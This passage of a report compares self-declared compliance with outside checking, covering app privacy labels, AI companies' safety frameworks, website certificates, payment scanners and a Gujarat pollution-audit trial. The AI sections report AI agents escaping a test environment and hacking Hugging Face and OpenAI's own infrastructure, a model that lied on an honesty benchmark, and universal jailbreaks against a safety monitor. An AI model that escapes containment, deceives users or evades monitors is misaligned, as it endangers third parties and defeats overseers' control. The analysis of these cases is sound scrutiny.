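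The 97% is probably too high as an estimate of false labels. A developer whose policy discloses more than its label may be hiding something from people who read only the label. But the policy may also cover the developer's other products, or come from a template that mentions data the app never collects. Ali and colleagues excluded passages that were explicitly about websites, but they acknowledge that neither the policy nor the label is a reliable record of what the app does.

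In *Comparing Privacy Labels of Applications in Android and iOS*, Khandelwal, Nayak and colleagues compared what developers told Apple and Google about the same app. They matched apps by name and then by the web address of the policy or developer. A manual check of 450 pairs found no wrong matches. About 100,000 apps had labels in both stores. The researchers report in the abstract that at least 60% of these apps had different practices on the two platforms, but in the introduction they report that 51.5% had inconsistent labels.

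Some differences between an app's Apple and Google privacy labels may be legitimate. Apple's label focuses on tracking and on whether data is linked to the user, while Google's focuses on collection, sharing and security. The iOS and Android versions of an app may also behave differently. A developer who wanted to hide a practice would have good reason to hide it in both stores, so differences between the labels suggest confusion more than deliberate deception.

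### Why labels are wrong

A developer may not know what the code it gets from other companies does. Those companies sometimes publish guides to filling in the privacy label, and Xiao and colleagues checked 18 guides from popular suppliers against the traffic. Nine were incorrect, four were incomplete and one was too vague to be useful. Flurry, an analytics company, collected precise locations from 76 apps, but its guide didn't list location as data to declare, so a developer who followed it would have published a false label in good faith.

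But ignorance doesn't explain every case involving outside code. Xiao and colleagues linked 250 apps with inaccurate labels to OneSignal, a notification service that receives user information developers choose to send it. One app for union members sent it social security numbers, which the app's label left out. The developer had to write the instruction to send them, though whoever filled in the label may not have known.

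Unclear definitions cause other errors. AppsFlyer's guide stated that it collected only approximate locations, but the researchers saw it receive precise coordinates. AppsFlyer may have misunderstood Apple's distinction between the two. *Do Android App Developers Accurately Report Collection of Privacy-Related Data?* (2024) compared the labels of popular Android apps with their code. According to *PrivPRISM* (Silva, Denipitiyage and colleagues, 2026), this work showed that developers struggle with Google's abstract definitions and lack tools to identify what their apps collect. *Unpacking Privacy Labels* (2023) found that developers also over-reported the purposes for which they collected data, which a developer trying to look good would be unlikely to do.

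Ali and colleagues estimate that 65% of the policies they evaluated may have come from templates. Some small businesses have even less control over what they declare, because they buy a ready-made app from a company that also fills in the label. Xiao and colleagues found inaccurate labels on 15 apps built by one such company, Appy Pie. All 15 were labelled "Data Not Collected", although the apps' own policies and descriptions disclosed some collection.

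The best evidence of deliberate omission comes from apps that seem to exploit a gap in Apple's rules, which don't require developers to declare data collected while a user browses the open web. Xiao and colleagues found 169 apps that sent users to a browser and passed their personal data to it. One of them, a Brazilian bank's app, added the phone's precise location to the web address, and the page then forwarded the location to nine other domains. The developer is unlikely to have added the coordinates by accident, but may have done so to make the page work rather than to avoid declaring them.

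Developers have a motive to leave sensitive data off their privacy labels. Ali and colleagues cite research showing that demand for an app falls when its label discloses such data. This motive doesn't prove that any particular developer lied.

### AI apps and chatbots

Georgiou, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *What's On Your Mind?*, tested 25 Android apps for mental health and life coaching, many of them built around an AI chatbot. In July and August 2026, they searched the apps' code for trackers, meaning other companies' tools for purposes such as advertising, analytics and crash reports. They found 127, of which the apps' privacy policies named only 19 (15%). The policies of 24 apps left out at least one tracker. Talkie, an AI companion app, contained 21 trackers, and its policy named none of them.

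A policy that omits a tracker's name isn't necessarily false, because European law lets companies disclose categories of recipients instead. Explicit promises are easier to test. The meditation app Aura told new users that their answers were "private and will not be shared", yet it contacted eight outside services, including Facebook and a Google advertising network. The researchers didn't establish what data these services received, so they couldn't tell whether it included the answers. They warn against treating any of their results as direct evidence of deliberate misconduct.

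It can be even harder to find out which AI company receives a user's words. Fourteen of the 25 policies mentioned outside AI services, but only five named them. The researchers could identify a provider if the app contacted it directly or named it in a file they could read. Rocky, a coaching app, sent the text of each coaching message to Amazon to turn it into speech, but its policy mentioned neither Amazon nor speech. If an app sends messages to its own server first, an outsider can't see where they go next.

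In *Tracking Conversations* (2026), Jazlan, Vekaria and colleagues found clearer contradictions when they tested 20 popular chatbot websites. They typed "pregnancy test near me" into each and recorded the traffic. Three sites, Genspark, SeaArt and ChatOn, sent readable text from both sides of the conversation to Microsoft Clarity, a service that records what users see and do on a page. All three sites' privacy policies named some outside recipients but left out Clarity. The researchers attribute most of the exposures they found to design or configuration choices, and Clarity can be set to mask text, so even these three cases could be the result of carelessness.

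Claude and OpenRouter did better, listing many of the outside companies on their sites and describing what data those companies received. Seven of the chatbots offered private modes, and in these the researchers saw no conversation text or user identities going to outside companies.

### Whether accuracy has improved

Recent studies give no evidence that labels have become reliable. Silva and colleagues found mismatches between Google's labels and the apps' privacy policies for 53% of 7,770 popular games and 61% of 1,711 other apps. They also searched the games' code for possible access to sensitive data such as location. The policies disclosed about 67% of this possible access and the labels only 36%. Some of this code may never run, so the undisclosed access represents potential rather than actual omissions.

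Khatun and Bello compared labels and policies for 6,051 Android apps from August and September 2025. The two texts disagreed on about a third of the entries, and more than 90% of the apps had at least one mismatch. The second figure is less alarming than it looks because each app had 14 categories of data to compare. If the software misread 5% of them at random, about half of all apps would show a mismatch even if every label matched its policy.

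The mismatches mostly made the label look better. The policy mentioned sharing that the label left out in 26% of entries, and the reverse happened in only 5%. By contrast, in New Zealand's web accessibility exercise, where agencies had little to gain by looking good, errors on many of the tests made them look worse. The imbalance in the app labels fits deliberate omission, but it could also have innocent explanations. Lawyers often write policies broadly, and Google lets developers leave sharing with service providers off the label. Khatun and Bello also counted a vague statement such as "we may share your information" as covering everything the app collected, although the imbalance remained when they treated such statements differently.

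These results and Lalaine's 67% can't show a trend, because they concern different stores and compare different things. *Longitudinal Compliance Analysis of Android Applications with Privacy Policies* (Hashmi, Waheed and colleagues, 2021) tracked successive versions of 268 Android apps, before Google introduced labels, and found a steady rise in data practices that the policies didn't disclose. Somebody would need to repeat one of the early traffic tests in the same way to find out whether labels have improved.

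### Observation without consent

The evidence about apps is better than the evidence about card payments or defence contracts because testers can observe apps on equipment they control. Developers can't choose the tester, the date or the sample, and they don't see the results first. Testing is also quick. At a minute per app, Koch and colleagues needed about 28 hours of running time on one phone. Xiao and colleagues could test about 600 apps a day with four iPhones, whereas the Pentagon's assessors had checked only 357 entities in total by 2024.

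Fixed categories also make privacy labels easier to check, because a computer can test whether an app that sends a user's location lists location on its label.

Developers can still make observation difficult. About a fifth of the apps that Xiao and colleagues tried to run crashed, often because they resisted the testing tools. Georgiou and colleagues could decrypt the traffic of only eight of the 20 apps they used fully. Traffic tests also miss anything a company passes on from its own server. They are therefore better at catching careless developers than skilled deceivers, and a low error rate would not rule out deceit.

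Simple tests alone haven't made privacy labels accurate, because app stores don't appear to use them to reject false labels. Koch and colleagues argue that Apple could run a basic traffic test before approving an app. The advertising identifier would be easy to check first, since the phone's operating system already detects when an app requests it without permission.

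## AI companies' safety-framework claims compared with the public record

Outsiders can install an app and record the data it sends, but an AI company applies most of its safety framework in private, through internal tests, staff meetings and release decisions. The public record consists mainly of what companies choose to publish about themselves.

Several groups have used the public record to score companies. These scores are easy to misread because they often combine three questions: whether a framework is good, whether the company has shown that it follows the framework, and whether it actually does. A company can easily keep every promise in an undemanding framework, and outsiders may not notice when a company breaks a strict one.

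### What the frameworks commit companies to

Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025, revised March 2026) scored the text of twelve frameworks against 65 criteria in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*. They adapted the criteria from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. One criterion is whether the company states the most risk it will accept, perhaps as a number of deaths or an amount of economic damage. They scored firm commitments higher than phrases such as "we may consider".

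Anthropic scored highest at 34%, just ahead of OpenAI at 33%. Cohere scored lowest at 8%, and the median was 18%. Low scores were predictable, because the older industries have had decades to develop their methods. But a framework that matched the best score any company earned on each criterion would score 54%, so most companies could improve a great deal by copying one another.

All twelve companies scored below 25% for defining acceptable risk in terms that an outsider could verify. Most kept discretion over whether to pause development. Seven scored zero for internal audit of their AI risks, and none promised to let outside evaluators report their findings without interference. Anthropic committed to an outside compliance review about once a year, but limited it to "procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes".

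Some promises became looser over time. An early version of Google DeepMind's framework gave twice the 2020 to 2024 rate of progress as an example of a dangerous speed-up in AI research. The next version referred only to "historical rates". xAI's February 2025 draft committed the company to having outsiders test its safeguards, but the August version dropped this commitment. Stelling and colleagues point out that a company can simplify its public wording while improving its internal practice. Neither company explained its changes clearly enough for a reader to tell whether that had happened.

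The study took every framework at face value, so its scores measure what companies promised rather than what they did. A company could also score well for setting a danger threshold even if the threshold was too high to be useful. Companies with less capable models may find it easier to make ambitious promises because they are less likely to have to act on them. G42, an Emirati company, came third with 24%, though SaferAI, which produced the study, had helped write G42's framework.

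The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) covers nine companies and evidence up to 3 June. Seven reviewers graded the companies in six areas, including safety frameworks, where Anthropic received a B−, OpenAI a C+, Google DeepMind a C and xAI a D. The institute divides this area into the same four topics as Stelling and colleagues, so the two assessments are less independent than they appear.

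The overall grades cover much more than safety frameworks. Anthropic's C+, the highest, also reflects matters such as whistleblowing and military work. In the framework category, Alibaba Cloud and Z.ai each received a D− without having published a framework, and the institute explains that these grades largely reflect Chinese regulation.

Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* notes that the institute has long campaigned for aggressive action against catastrophic AI risk, and that several of its reviewers share its concerns. Four of the nine companies didn't answer its survey, including Mistral, which objected that the index penalises companies that let customers run and adapt models themselves.

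### Public evidence that companies keep their promises

Wang, Huang and colleagues, in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, examined whether AI companies had shown that they kept eight commitments the White House obtained from them, mostly in 2023. These commitments are separate from the companies' own frameworks and include testing models for dangerous abilities and protecting model weights, the files that would let a thief run a copy of the model.

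The researchers divided the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators and scored 16 companies on each, using evidence the companies had published by the end of 2024. Two of the researchers scored every item separately and agreed on 76% of the 480 scores. They settled the rest with their colleagues.

The average score was 54%, ranging from 13% for Apple to 83% for OpenAI. For the security of model weights it was only 17%, and eleven companies scored zero. (The body of the paper gives 22.9% for weight security, but only the 17% in the abstract is consistent with the scores it reports for individual companies.)

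A zero means the researchers found no adequate public evidence of compliance, which doesn't prove a breach. Only one of the eight commitments required public reporting, and describing security in detail might help an attacker. But OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft published enough to earn two of the three points for weight security, so the need for secrecy doesn't fully explain the zeros.

The scores can also be too high. The researchers relied on companies' own documents, so a company could earn a point by describing a practice it followed badly or not at all. Companies scored 92% on average for labelling AI-generated sound and images, partly because companies that made no sound or image models passed automatically.

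The three sets of results look very different when placed side by side.

| Company | Framework text (Stelling and colleagues) | Framework grade (Future of Life Institute) | Public evidence of keeping White House commitments (Wang and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34% | B− | 80% |
| OpenAI | 33% | C+ | 83% |
| Meta | 21% | C− | 67% |
| Google (Google DeepMind in the first two columns) | 20% | C | 77% |
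| Microsoft | 18% | Not graded | 73% |
| Amazon | 18% | Not graded | 67% |
| xAI | 16% | D | Not scored |
| Nvidia | 16% | Not graded | 50% |
| Cohere | 8% | Not graded | 43% |

OpenAI scored 33% on how demanding its safety framework is compared with practice in other dangerous industries, and 83% on how much evidence it published about a different and vaguer set of promises. Either figure could accurately be reported as its score on safety promises, but neither estimates the share of its declarations that are true.

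### OpenAI and the missing safeguards

Four disputed cases come closer to showing whether companies follow their frameworks. Brittney Gallagher of the watchdog group The Midas Project describes them in modelrepublic. The group looks for violations, so its cases can't show how common violations are.

OpenAI's case depends on the wording of one table in its *Preparedness Framework* (2025), which lists the safeguards OpenAI requires for a model with "High" ability in cybersecurity. If the company uses the model internally on a large scale, these include safeguards against misalignment, in which the model itself acts against its developers' intentions. The table lists no other condition for requiring them.

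According to a neighbouring column on the risks, a model able to get around OpenAI's controls could be dangerous "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, roughly the ability to carry out a long series of harmful actions without human direction.

In February 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, which it was already using internally. It was the first model the company treated as High in cybersecurity. OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), the safety report for the release, acknowledges that the company's monitoring of internal use wouldn't have been adequate for a formal report on safeguards against internal risks. OpenAI's defence therefore depends mainly on the claim that such a report wasn't required.

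OpenAI argued that the requirement didn't apply because the company had meant to require these safeguards only for models that also had long-range autonomy. It called its own wording "ambiguous" and promised to clarify it. A spokesperson said that the model hadn't shown such autonomy in indirect tests and that internal experts had confirmed this (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*).

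The framework's wording more naturally supports The Midas Project's reading, since the condition appears in the description of the risk and not in the list of requirements. AI Lab Watch's *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, written before the dispute, also interprets High cybersecurity ability as triggering the safeguards, but qualifies this with "probably". That qualification suggests OpenAI's reading isn't absurd, but the company announced its reading in the same document as the release that depended on it.

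Even on OpenAI's interpretation, the evidence that it didn't need the safeguards was thin. The company admitted that it had no robust test for long-range autonomy. It treated the model as High in cybersecurity because it couldn't rule that out, yet treated it as lacking autonomy because it had no evidence of autonomy. If OpenAI had been equally cautious about both, it would have needed the safeguards under either interpretation. According to the safety report, US government testers also saw the model make progress on difficult cybersecurity tasks over tens of hours. This makes a confident denial of long-range autonomy harder to justify, though it doesn't prove that the model met OpenAI's definition.

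California's attorney general would neither confirm nor deny an investigation, and no public ruling appears to have settled the dispute. In September, the Midas Project made a second allegation, that OpenAI had released its Astra models without publishing risk assessments it had committed to publish, including one on the danger of losing control of a model (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*). Anyone can check whether a document is missing from a company's website, but its absence doesn't show whether the company carried out the assessment.

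### California's lawsuit against OpenAI

In November 2026, California's attorney general sued OpenAI over the hacking of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In July, AI agents running on experimental OpenAI models had escaped from a test environment and broken into Hugging Face's systems. The California Department of Justice's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI had assured the public that it ran such tests under strict control and constant oversight. It also alleges that the company missed or ignored signs of the escape in the weeks before the attack.

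If the state proves these allegations, OpenAI's assurances about its oversight were false. But the state brought the case under unfair competition and public nuisance laws, not under SB 53, the law that requires companies to publish frameworks. The incident fell outside SB 53's disclosure and enforcement rules, according to a Politico report cited in The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*. A court could therefore decide whether OpenAI misled the public without deciding whether it followed its framework.

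### Google's updated Deep Think

In its safety framework, Google commits to new evaluations when an update brings "meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance". On 12 February 2026, Google updated Deep Think, a mode of its Gemini 3 model. The new version scored 84.6% on a test of abstract reasoning, compared with 31.1% for the ordinary Gemini 3 Pro.

When The Midas Project asked for new risk evaluations, a Google spokesperson replied that Deep Think ran on Gemini 3 Pro and that the existing evaluations applied. The spokesperson later said that further evaluations by Google had confirmed the model was safe to launch. A week after the update, Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro with its own safety documentation. Gallagher infers that Deep Think had been running on Gemini 3.1 Pro all along.

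If Gallagher is right, Google's first answer was false and users had access for a week to a model whose evaluations nobody outside Google had seen. But Google may still have kept its commitment, which, as Gallagher quotes it, requires evaluations but doesn't mention publishing them before release. The large gap in scores is also between a special mode and an ordinary one, so some of it may have existed before the update. Knowing when Google finished its extra evaluations would settle much of the dispute.

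### xAI's limit on lying

In August 2025, xAI published a safety framework that, by Gallagher's account, barred it from deploying a model that lied more than 50% of the time on MASK, an honesty benchmark. A week later, it released Grok Code Fast 1, a coding model that had lied 71.9% of the time on the same benchmark.

xAI replied that the limit didn't apply to a model designed for coding. Gallagher argues that such models may need the limit more, because they often act on a user's behalf instead of only answering questions. That is a good reason to write the rule more broadly, but it doesn't show what the rule covered. If the framework contained no exemption for coding models, xAI broke it by a wide margin.

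However, the limit may never have been as firm as it sounds. The Future of Life Institute found that xAI had no procedure linking a breached threshold to a release decision, which made its thresholds "effectively non-binding".

A later model, Grok 4.1 Thinking, scored 49%, just under the limit. xAI may have made this model more honest because of the limit, which would be a success for the framework, or it may have adjusted the model until it passed. That single score fits either explanation, so an independent checker would want to repeat the test with questions the company hadn't seen.

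Stelling and colleagues also report that xAI released Grok 4 in July 2025 without a model card, the usual summary of a model's tests and limits, although the company had committed to sharing evaluation results.

### Anthropic's abandoned pause

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy had committed the company to pause if a model reached a dangerous level of ability before the matching safeguards were ready. Version 3, released in February 2026, dropped that commitment.

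Anthropic's promise to pause was valuable because it was supposed to bind the company when stopping would be expensive. Since Anthropic could withdraw the promise at that point, it gave the public much less protection than it seemed to. Jared Kaplan, the company's chief scientist, told TIME that Anthropic couldn't make unilateral commitments while competitors were "blazing ahead". Revising a framework doesn't breach it, and Stelling and colleagues credit Anthropic with explaining its reasons for the change at length.

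Holden Karnofsky, one of the policy's designers, said the company was under pressure to declare dangerous abilities absent because following the policy could have been commercially devastating. If a model crossed certain thresholds, the company would have had to slow down while rivals kept building. According to Gallagher, Karnofsky didn't believe this pressure had led the company to make unreasonable judgements.

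Karnofsky knew the policy well, but he gave this account while explaining why Anthropic had abandoned it. The pressure he describes helps justify the change, and his assurance about past judgements protects the company's earlier declarations. The pressure is easy to believe because it follows from what the policy demanded, but the assurance is harder to assess without the test results and the discussions about them.

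A rule like this can raise b, the share of non-conforming organisations that declare conformance anyway, because a company that reads a borderline result as a pass can launch next week, while reading it as a fail would stop work for months.

Dropping the pause may make Anthropic's declarations more honest, since the company has less to lose by admitting that a model is dangerous. Defence contractors can report a security gap along with a plan to fix it, and they admit to many gaps. But they still have to write the plan. If an AI company admits to a dangerous ability and then carries on as before, the public is accurately informed but little better protected.

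The Future of Life Institute found that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had also weakened or voided their pledges to pause unilaterally, in some cases by making them depend on what competitors do. For example, one of Meta's thresholds applies only if its model would "uniquely" enable a particular threat. A Meta model that met this threshold could therefore stop meeting it once a rival released a similar model, so whether Meta's declaration was true would depend partly on another company's product.

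### Two documents for one company

In December 2025, Anthropic also published the separate compliance framework that Gallagher criticises as thinner than its voluntary policy. OpenAI published a similar document, its Frontier Governance Framework, in May 2026. OpenAI says its Preparedness Framework includes practices that go beyond current legal requirements, while the Frontier Governance Framework applies the relevant parts to those requirements.

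A company with one document for legal compliance and another for its voluntary policy can truthfully declare that it complies with the law while departing from the policy. This could matter in a dispute about internal use, like the one over GPT-5.3-Codex, because OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* applies to models the company has released but only "in some cases" to models it uses internally.

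Gallagher sees Anthropic's second document as an attempt to minimise its legal commitments. A company might also separate the documents to keep making ambitious promises without risking a fine each time it misses one. Both explanations suggest that penalising companies for breaking their own rules can discourage them from putting demanding ones in the legally enforceable version.

### Bad news that companies published themselves

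Companies also publish results that make them look bad. OpenAI's safety report for GPT-5.3-Codex describes two tests of an automated monitor that was supposed to block dangerous cybersecurity help. In one, hired testers spent 1,375 hours looking for universal jailbreaks, meaning methods that reliably get around a safeguard for many different requests. They found six methods that worked on all the sample requests and another 14 that partly worked. In the other, testers found 132 cases in which the monitor failed to block something it should have blocked.

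The British government's AI Security Institute needed only about ten hours to develop a universal jailbreak. OpenAI reported this as well, along with a success rate of about 78% when the testers could try up to 200 times. Publishing such unflattering figures is evidence of candour, but it is weaker evidence of caution, because OpenAI released the model anyway, arguing that it had other layers of protection.

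OpenAI has also declared that one of its models has a dangerous ability, although the pressure Karnofsky described would push a company to do the opposite. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced that Astra had reached the "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity, the highest in its framework, making it the first model the company had placed at that level. The declaration could have delayed Astra's development, because the 2025 framework required OpenAI to halt development of such a model until it had specified adequate safeguards.

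OpenAI may have had self-interested reasons to acknowledge the ability. Saying that a model can find and exploit unknown flaws in well-protected systems also advertises the model, and OpenAI might have looked foolish denying an ability that outside testers could soon discover. But the case shows that a company under commercial pressure won't always deny that its model has a dangerous ability.

OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack although SB 53 didn't require it to, and Anthropic and Meta disclosed similar escapes within days, according to The Next Web. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* acknowledges that the company's models got around the controls meant to isolate them and also compromised parts of its own research infrastructure. OpenAI deserves some credit for the disclosure, but it had little chance of keeping the attack secret. According to the state's complaint,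 OpenAI says it learned of its loss of control only when Hugging Face told it about the attack.

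## Whether outside checkers are more accurate than declarants

Hugging Face noticed the attack on its systems before OpenAI knew of it, but a victim has a strong reason to look. An auditor has less reason to find fault with a company that chose and pays it. Evidence from websites, card payments, privacy seals and factories suggests that checkers hired this way often miss or excuse serious faults, and that changing who picks and pays them can make a large difference.

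### Certified and self-declared websites

The most direct comparison comes from web accessibility. Keith, Floratos and Whitney (2012), in *Certification or Conformance*, tested 100 websites in Germany, Italy, the Netherlands, Spain and the UK that claimed to meet accessibility standards. Some had a certificate from a national body, while the others had declared conformance themselves and displayed a WCAG logo.

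The researchers ran an automated tool on 25 pages of each site. If a site had ten or fewer failures, they also inspected five pages by hand. According to a published summary of the paper, certified sites failed an average of 3.6 criteria and self-declared sites failed an average of 5. Only two sites passed every check at level A, the most basic level, one certified by an Italian body and one by a Dutch body. None of the 24 commercial sites did well enough to be inspected by hand.

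The certified sites did somewhat better, but almost all still failed the test. The test used the 2008 version of WCAG, so a site that claimed to meet the earlier version could fail without having made a false claim.

Two passes are also too few to show that certificates are more reliable. Christophe Strobbe, an accessibility researcher at the University of Leuven, made this point about the study's original report (Strobbe 2011). If half the sites had certificates and the passes were due to luck, both would fall among the certified sites about a quarter of the time. The averages are better evidence because they draw on every site. But an organisation that cares enough to seek a certificate may have built a better site anyway, so the certifier may not be responsible for the whole gap of 1.4 criteria.

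Certifiers can also miss faults because they can't check everything. PowerMapper's *Can website accessibility declarations be trusted?* (2011) estimates that testing a site of 10,000 pages by hand would take more than 200 working days, at ten minutes a page. PowerMapper makes the automated tool used in the study, so it gains if people think manual testing is impractical. Certificates go out of date too. Boudreau, an accessibility certifier, told a W3C mailing list that treating them as valid for a year had been a mistake, and recommended stating only the date on which the site conformed.

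### A test shop with planted faults

A checker is easier to judge when somebody already knows the right answer. Rahaman and colleagues scanned 1,203 real shops and also built a fake one, in which they planted 35 security faults. No outside scan can detect six of these, such as storing card numbers unencrypted. The other 29 are detectable, and a merchant must fix 26 of them to pass.

The researchers then signed up with six commercial scanning services, four approved by the PCI council and two that sold PCI scans without its approval. Each service first scanned the shop with every fault in place. The researchers then fixed only what the service required and ordered another scan, repeating this until the shop passed.

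| Scanner | Listed price | Approved by the council | Faults found (of 29) | Faults left when the shop passed | Faults left that the scanner had reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $2,995 a year | Yes | 17 | 18 | 7 |
| 2 | $2,190 a year | Yes | 21 | 7 | 0 |
| 3 | $67 a month | No | 7 | 25 | 4 |
| 4 | $495 a year | Yes | 17 | 18 | 7 |
| 5 | $250 a year | Yes | 16 | 15 | 3 |
| 6 | $59 a quarter | No | 16 | 20 | 7 |

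Scanners 1 and 4 have identical results because they use the same scanning system. (The researchers' totals for remaining faults differ by one in places from their item-by-item results.)

All six services certified a shop with serious faults. None detected that it sent login details over an unencrypted connection. They also missed both places where an attacker could take control of the database by typing commands into a login form (SQL injection).

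According to the shop's logs, each scanning service sent between about 24,000 and 147,000 requests, many of them probing for this kind of hole. Such holes are difficult to find from outside. When the researchers tried four general-purpose website scanners, only one found either of the two holes.

Scanners detected other faults but graded them as low in severity or merely informational, so these didn't block the certificate. Sometimes this was legitimate, because the standard doesn't require merchants to fix three of the 29 faults. But all six services detected that the shop's database accepted connections from the open internet, and only Scanners 2 and 5 required a fix. The industry's scanning guidelines call for an automatic failure in that case. Five of the six services broke the guidelines by letting through faults like this.

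The experiment can't show why the scanners were lenient, but a merchant picks and pays for its own scanner and has little reason to pick a strict one. Scanner 2 required 21 fixes, while Scanner 1, which costs more, required only 10. Scanner 2 also reported a nonexistent SQL injection vulnerability because it misinterpreted how the shop stored a customer's choice of currency, and the researchers had to rewrite working code to get the certificate. A merchant who went through that might well switch to a more lenient scanner.

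Even the weakest scanner got three faults fixed, and the best got most of them fixed, so a merchant gains something from the list of faults. The bank that receives the certificate learns much less, because it can't tell from a pass whether seven faults remain or 25.

### Privacy seals and the case against TRUSTe

Adverse selection helps explain why sites with TRUSTe's privacy seal were less trustworthy than uncertified ones, but Edelman also documents that the company did little after awarding a seal. It had revoked only two certifications in ten years. From January 2003, it received 3,416 complaints about its members and concluded that none required a member to change its practices or undergo an on-site audit.

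Many of those complaints may have been trivial, but TRUSTe investigated at least one serious matter. In 2004 it looked into complaints about Gratis Internet and cleared the company. A later case brought by New York's attorney general revealed that Gratis had sold the personal details of 7.2 million users, despite promising not to.

TRUSTe earned a fee only when it certified a site. In its reply to Edelman, TRUSTe stated that an accreditation programme like its own would "err on the side of rating companies as trustworthy". Under that policy few deserving sites miss out, but a larger share of undeserving sites pass, which makes the seal less useful to people who rely on it to avoid bad sites.

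Like TRUSTe, the Better Business Bureau charged the sites it certified, up to $7,000 a year, but it also required them to belong to a local branch and have a satisfactory record of handling complaints. Its few certified sites did no worse than uncertified ones, which suggests that the fee alone doesn't explain TRUSTe's poor results.

The US Federal Trade Commission later took action against TRUSTe, alleging that it had skipped promised annual reviews more than 1,000 times between 2006 and 2013 and had misrepresented itself as a non-profit (FTC (2015)). TRUSTe settled without admitting wrongdoing and paid $200,000, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Regulators say Web privacy firm Truste deceived consumers* (2014).

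The law firm Winston & Strawn's *Seal program TRUSTe settles FTC charges* reports that TRUSTe maintained the missing reviews were less than 10% of those due. If so, most reviews took place, though the commission's count doesn't measure how thorough they were. Visitors couldn't tell which sites TRUSTe had skipped, because all the sites displayed the seal. The settlement came to less than $200 for each missed review. According to MediaPost's *TRUSTe Finalizes Settlement With FTC*, the commission defended the sum as a significant portion of what clients had paid for the missed reviews.

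### The allegations against Delve

A 2026 dispute over security certificates raises the same concern. Delve is a startup whose software helps companies obtain ISO 27001 certificates and SOC 2 reports. A SOC 2 report gives an outside auditor's opinion on a company's security controls. Business customers often ask for these documents before they trust a supplier with their data. In March, an anonymous writer accused Delve of faking evidence, writing the auditors' conclusions for them and using audit firms that approved reports without a real examination (deepdelver, 2026, *Delve*).

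Delve has denied this. According to IANS Research's *Delve Allegations Expose Weak Points in Modern Compliance* (2026), Delve says that it doesn't issue the reports, that independent auditors are responsible for the opinions in them, and that the supposedly pre-filled evidence was standard templates.

The allegations rest partly on 494 leaked SOC 2 reports. Cyber Matters' *The Delve Reckoning*, a blog post, states that 493 of them were essentially the same document with the client's name changed, and even shared the same grammatical errors. None of the 259 reports that covered a period, rather than a single date, recorded a security incident. How unlikely this is depends on how common reportable incidents are among young companies, though the blog post treats it as nearly impossible. If each client had a 2% chance of an incident during the period, the chance that all 259 would have none is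 about 0.5%, but if each had a 0.5% chance, it is about 27%.

Templates could also explain much of the repeated wording. The blog reports another allegation that they couldn't explain, which is that an auditor's conclusion existed before the client had described its own systems. Dated drafts of the reports would be the best way to check that.

If the allegations are true, the auditors relied on referrals from a software company that promised its customers speed. An auditor who refused to pass those customers would have risked losing all the company's referrals, a stronger pressure than the fear of losing one client. Kelly (2026), in *Rubber-Stamp Audits*, warns company boards that low-cost SOC providers are multiplying and that some reviews may involve little actual checking. One disputed case can't show how many such reports are worthless.

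### The Gujarat trial

The best evidence that checkers can become more honest comes from a randomised trial in the Indian state of Gujarat. The state requires factories with high pollution potential to have a yearly environmental audit. Auditors visit three times, measure pollutants in the air and waste water, and report to the regulator. The factory chooses and pays the auditor.

The system already had strong formal safeguards. Auditors needed technical qualifications and had to renew their certification every two years. A firm could audit the same factory for no more than three years in a row, and the regulator could ban a firm for inaccurate reports. Yet *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) found that factories paid about 24,000 rupees ($480) for an audit, while auditing a typical textile plant should have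 cost the auditor about 40,000 rupees, so some auditors were probably not taking all the measurements.

The trial covered 473 factories around Ahmedabad and Surat in 2009 and 2010. The researchers randomly put about half of them under a new system with four changes:

1. The researchers assigned an auditor to each factory at random.
2. A central fund paid the auditor a fixed 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and leave a small profit.
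3. Engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks and without warning the factory.
4. In the second year, auditors whose readings came closest to the repeat readings earned more. The most accurate half received 52,500 rupees an audit and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

Towards the end, the colleges also took repeat readings at factories under the old system, so that the researchers could compare the two.

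Under the old system, auditors reported about 85% of readings as within the legal limit, but only 56% of the repeat readings were. For dust and soot particles, auditors reported 7% of factories over the limit, when 59% were. They reported 73% of factories in the narrow band just below the limit, compared with 19% in the repeat readings. Honest measurements taken on different days would differ in both directions and wouldn't cluster just below the limit, so the auditors almost certainly made up many of their numbers.

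Under the new system, auditors reported 67% of readings as within the limit, against about 62% in the repeat readings. This gap was about 80% smaller than under the old system. If auditors passed every reading that deserved to pass, then b, the share of excessive readings they also passed, would have been 65% under the old system and 14% under the new one. A report that a reading was within the limit would have been right about 66% of the time before and 92% after.

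Some audit firms worked under both systems at once, with the same staff and equipment. They reported more honestly, recording violations more often, at the factories where they had been assigned, the central fund paid them, and the client could not replace them. The change therefore can't have come only from better auditors joining the new system.

Factories under the new system also polluted less, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations about six months after the last audits. Nearly all the reduction was in water pollution, and most of it came from the dirtiest factories. The share of readings within the limit rose by less than three percentage points, which could be due to chance. Duflo and colleagues attribute this pattern to the regulator, which reserved its harshest penalties for factories far over the limit, so a factory slightly over it had little to fear from an honest report. The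 average reduction depends partly on a few factories with extreme readings, and capping those readings lowers it to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations.

The researchers introduced the changes together, so they couldn't measure how much each one contributed. Reported pollution at the factories under the new system jumped at the start of the second year, when the bonuses for accuracy began. This is some evidence that the bonuses mattered, but something else could have changed at the same time.

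The new system also cost nearly twice the usual fee, not counting the repeat visits, and was paid for with money raised for the study. A permanent version would need a levy on factories or public funds. False reporting fell substantially but did not disappear. Auditors still put 39% of factories just below the limit for particles, while repeat readings put 14% there.

### Choice, payment, re-checks and access

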